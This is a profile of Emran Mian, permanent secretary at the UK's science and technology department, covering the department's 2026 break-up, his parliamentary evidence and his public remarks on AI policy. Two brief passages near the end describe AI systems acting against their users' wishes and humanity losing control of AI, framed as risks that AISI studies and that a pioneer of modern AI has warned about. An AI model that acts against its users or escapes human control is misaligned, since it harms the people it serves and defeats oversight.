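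The abolition may have had another motive. City AM's unnamed sources said the idea began in the Cabinet Office, and Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said it "came from the cabinet secretary". He claimed that officials at the centre of government had resented losing GDS in 2024. No 10 and DSIT declined to comment. The theory fits the transfer of AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, but if the aim was to get GDS back, it is hard to explain why GDS went to DCMS.

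Onwurah accepted that spreading science and technology across government had merit. But she worried that splitting the work three ways would fragment it and overload departments that lacked the capacity to deal with it, Trendall (2026) reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, objected that reorganisations like this "basically distract departments for a year", in a post quoted in Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*.

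The Institute for Government, which had seen a clear logic in DSIT, called the break-up a mistake. Dunlop, writing for the institute in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argued that the department had just recovered from one upheaval and now faced another. She said such changes could cost hundreds of millions of pounds in lost productivity, new IT and the alignment of salaries. She wrote that if Burnham thought DSIT was too weak, he should have given it more support.

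Ball attributes GDS's early success after 2011 to the Cabinet Office's power to force reluctant departments to cooperate, and he describes the culture department (DCMS) as a "minnow". Dunlop points out that GDS struggled to change government from the Cabinet Office too. On either account, DCMS looks like a difficult base for GDS, because it has less influence over other departments than the Cabinet Office and covers a wider range of subjects than DSIT did.

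Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, also doubted that DSIT had been an unqualified success. Ball quotes his list of its faults, which included low morale, "perpetual restructuring", "leadership questions" and slow progress on important policies. Freeguard did not name Mian, and some of the restructuring was Starmer's doing, but morale and leadership are a permanent secretary's responsibility. Nick Hillman, a commentator on higher education, took a calmer view of the abolition, arguing in *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* (2026) that the people in charge matter more than how departments are arranged.

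In early August, two weeks after the announcement, ministers had not confirmed which teams would go where. Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state and asked for answers by 21 August (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). She said the uncertainty affected thousands of civil servants. By then there was also news of funding cuts at Jodrell Bank, a radio observatory in Cheshire, which she cited as an example of where "accountability is needed" (Times Higher Education, 2026, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*). Less than a month earlier, she had asked Mian and Kendall who was accountable for astronomy funding.

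### Mian's position since July 2026

Mian gave up his role as head of the digital and data profession when it moved to DCMS with GDS. Susannah Storey, the permanent secretary there, replaced him, so the profession continued to have a permanent secretary in charge. Markson, who reported the handover on 4 August, still described Mian as permanent secretary at DSIT.

Mian did not lead any of the three departments that took over the department's work. Storey stayed at DCMS. Amanda Brooks was interim head of BIST until the government named Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, as its head on 8 September. Little won the post through an internal competition, and *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary* does not mention Mian. On 4 December the Cabinet Office announced in *Juliet Chua appointed as the Interim Permanent Secretary* (2026) that Chua would take over at the Office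 for the Prime Minister and Cabinet from 1 January 2027.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a new post for Mian or of his leaving the civil service.

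## What has he said in public about AI?

Most of Mian's public statements about AI explain government policy, as his job required. He has also given some opinions on how the civil service should run technology programmes and hire people who understand them. He has said little about AI's dangers. In the statements covered here, he doesn't give his own view on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

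| Kind of statement | How much there is | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of ministers' policy | The largest share | AI regulation, checks on AI products, research funding |
| Views on how government should work | A moderate amount, mostly from 2026 | Old computer systems, recruitment, risk in new programmes |
| Views on AI's dangers | A few sentences | Chatbot errors, deepfakes, public trust |

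### Appearances before committees

Parliament's committee record for him, *Emran Mian*, lists two transcripts, published on 8 December 2025 and 16 January 2026. The hearings took place on 3 December (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2025) and 15 January (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2026).

The record is incomplete. Mian gave evidence at least twice as director general and at least twice more as permanent secretary, including a Lords hearing in March 2026 for which UK Parliament's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) names him as a witness. The known hearings that dealt with AI or with DSIT's work as a whole are:

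- November 2023: Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, inquiry into the governance of AI
- 5 November 2024: Lords Science and Technology Committee, general session with Peter Kyle
- 3 December 2025: Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, general session with Liz Kendall
- 15 January 2026: Public Accounts Committee, inquiry into the use of data analytics against fraud and error
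- 3 March 2026: Lords Science and Technology Committee, general session with Kendall and Lord Vallance, the science minister
- 8 July 2026: Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, general session with Kendall

General sessions range across a department's work and don't normally lead to a report, so the committees' formal verdicts come from the two inquiries.

### Evidence as director general

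In 2023 Mian defended the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators before the Commons committee, which had called for a short AI bill that August. In its final report, in May 2024, the committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved too weak, and said the £10 million offered to regulators was not enough. It was criticising ministers' policy more than Mian's account of it.

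He spoke only briefly at the Lords hearing a year later. DSIT had that day begun a trial with 15,000 businesses of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about government services and rules. Viscount Stansgate asked how the department would monitor it. Mian replied that DSIT had limited the trial because the tool needed more testing, and wanted users to report what was useful and what was wrong. "At this stage it will make mistakes," he said, according to the Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Kyle added that it was an innovation for a secretary of state to admit this about a new service. DSIT launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app in 2026, Civil Service World reported.

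### Copilot, assurance and universities

At the December 2025 hearing, Dame Chi Onwurah asked why DSIT planned to save only £32 million a year by 2028–29. By her calculation this was less than 0.5% of its budget, and she thought it a poor advertisement for digital transformation. Mian said DSIT could save money by merging the human resources, finance and communications teams of the bodies it was absorbing, and that better use of digital technology would save some more.

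Onwurah asked whether he was budgeting for those digital savings. He did not give a sum, but said that DSIT had been the first department to give all its staff Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, and that Copilot was saving the average official about half an hour a day (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025).

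A trial with 20,000 officials across government in late 2024 had produced a similar figure, 26 minutes a day, but it relied on users' own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade also tested Copilot and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Mian acknowledged part of this problem when he said DSIT needed to add up the minutes and think about "entire workflows". Half an hour saved a few minutes at a time doesn't reduce a department's costs unless managers reorganise the work around it.

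Dr Allison Gardner, another member, asked about AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are accurate, fair and safe. She was concerned that many of the firms selling these checks were unregulated. Mian said a government fund to develop the market would open in spring 2026 as planned, and that DSIT was looking for a partner with expertise to help run it. He argued that staff and customers have more confidence in a company's AI when the company has good processes for governance, ethics and transparency. He did not answer the part of her question about how the government would regulate assurance firms.

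MPs also wanted social media companies to reveal how their algorithms choose what people see. Kendall said Ofcom could already demand this information where it suspected illegal content or harm to children, and Mian said that was his understanding too. Emily Darlington objected that Ofcom would not act without evidence and a complaint, and that outsiders could not gather evidence without access to the algorithms. The committee decided to test this by sending Ofcom a complaint.

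At a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing in July 2026, the Conservative MP George Freeman said DSIT had become "very AI-focused" and that some regional research clusters felt left behind. Mian replied that much of the UK's strength in AI came from its universities, so the two were not in competition. He pointed to £60 million that UKRI was giving two groups of universities to develop British AI models. According to a summary on Beyond The Vote, a website about Parliament, Onwurah's follow-up letter a week later dealt with other matters, such as the altered minutes at the physics funding council and an online advertising taskforce (*Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology*, 2026).

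### Old systems and poor data

The Public Accounts Committee's January 2026 hearing was about data analytics, which ranges from simple checks on payments to AI that helps identify suspicious ones. GDS had estimated that better use of it could prevent up to £6 billion in losses from fraud and error. Catherine McKinnell asked whether that was realistic. The committee's *Government use of data analytics* (2026) records Mian's reply that the figure was an illustration of what might be possible, not a target. DSIT had published it partly to argue for more money in the 2025 spending review, and he considered that a success because planned spending on data and digital work had roughly doubled. His answer was frank but left MPs without a figure for judging progress.

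Mian said much of the government's data was not good enough to analyse because it was unreliable or sat on old systems. He planned to find the most useful datasets, bring them up to common standards and let departments request them through a single exchange, which DSIT was testing with a few users. In the meantime, a group of experts would help departments with legal and practical obstacles. McKinnell told the witnesses that it all felt "rather intangible".

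Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the chair, cited an estimate that 28% of government systems were out of date, and said such systems were hard to use with AI. Mian said this happened because departments short of money fix the service that is failing now and put off replacing the system underneath, which feels important but not urgent. DSIT was creating dashboards to track whether departments did the work. On recruitment, he accepted that the private sector paid far more for senior specialists, but said good people were still coming, including a new chief AI officer who had worked at Spotify and Meta.

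The Public Accounts Committee published its report, *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026), on 27 March. MPs called the use of data analytics "underdeveloped" and made six recommendations, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). They also accused the government of lacking "modernising ambition" and criticised old technology and weak leadership, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC*. They were criticising the government as a whole, and Mian had appeared beside officials from the Treasury and the Public Sector Fraud Authority.

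Mian also wrote to the Public Accounts Committee in 2026 about its recommendations from an earlier inquiry, to which his predecessor, Sarah Munby, had given evidence in January 2025 (the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025)). On 11 May he wrote that departments could not replace contractors with permanent digital staff unless the Treasury and Cabinet Office changed some of their controls, for example by exempting trainees from limits on staff numbers (Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)). A week later he defended postponed deadlines for some of the work as more "feasible". He also reported that public bodies could now buy AI from 598 suppliers through one purchasing system, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms (Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)).

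Clifton-Brown was meanwhile pressing him on old systems. DSIT had refused to identify the most urgent cases within six months because it was still working out how many there were. Clifton-Brown replied in April that DSIT already knew enough to start, and that delay increased the risk of cyber attacks and held back AI, according to Beyond The Vote (2026). In a letter published on 4 June, Mian still did not accept the six-month limit, but he described a trial at the environment department in which AI tools for repairing old software did nine months of work in four weeks. DSIT had since extended the trial to four other public bodies (Beyond The Vote, 2026). This is the largest benefit from AI that he has claimed, but it is based on one pilot and an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

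### Optimism and recruitment

When the government announced his promotion in June 2025, Mian said he had applied because he was "hugely optimistic" about what science, technology and AI could do for people's lives, public services and economic growth. He added that there was "no cap on how ambitious we should be", according to *New Permanent Secretary at Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Statements in appointment notices are nearly always enthusiastic, and this one was too short to discuss risks or particular uses of AI.

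In February 2026, he wrote in his introduction to the candidate pack for the AI director general post that "few things matter more" than the way AI was combining with other new technologies. He wanted someone with technical curiosity and strong judgement who could set a clear direction, trust experts and build coalitions. He thought government should be a "confident partner" that backed growth while making sure regulation kept pace and earned public trust (DSIT). Ministers also wanted both growth and trusted regulation, and he did not say which should take priority if they conflicted.

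He was a little more specific about his optimism in his 2026 interview with Civil Service World, saying the country was at a "special technology inflection point", when government could offer digital services that had been impossible ten years earlier. His colleague Emily Middleton gave most of the interview's detail about AI tools, including which trials had worked and which DSIT had closed.

### What he means by risk

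In the same interview, Mian argued that government should keep its strengths, such as accountability and care with public money, but that managing everything through process slows officials down and discourages initiative. He gave AISI, the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund and the GOV.UK app as examples of a better approach. Each had required the department to "move quickly and trust teams to get on with delivery". He accepted that moving quickly carried some risk, but thought it justified when officials were confident that the outcome was important enough.

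He was talking about risk in running government programmes. A new team may hire the wrong people or launch a service that doesn't work, and a fund that invests in young companies will probably lose money on some of them. AISI studies a different kind of risk, in which AI systems themselves cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone to make a weapon or by acting against their users' wishes. Mian's remark is consistent with thinking that AI companies are moving too fast or with wanting Britain to have more of them, since either could be a reason to want AISI to hire quickly.

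The two sorts of risk can overlap when the government's own product uses AI. GOV.UK Chat, for example, could embarrass the department and mislead the people who relied on it. Mian supported a limited trial of it before a wider launch, a more cautious position than the interview alone might suggest.

### AI's dangers

Mian's most direct statement about harm from AI is in the February 2026 pack. He wrote that AI was accelerating online threats such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), which he said were used for abuse, fraud and impersonation. He added that ministers had made the subject a clear priority. He also described AISI as a centre for evaluating the most advanced AI systems and producing credible work on safety and security. He did not say how likely or serious he thought the dangers were.

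When Mian has appeared beside ministers, they have answered the larger questions about AI. At the 2024 hearing of the Lords Science and Technology Committee, Lord Strasburger raised the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that humanity could lose control of the technology. Kyle said such dangers had to be "taken very seriously" and promised a law that would require companies to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. In December 2025 Onwurah asked whether there would be an AI bill, and Kendall replied that she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". Mian did not add to either answer. Officials usually leave questions about future laws to ministers, so his silence does not show whether he agreed.
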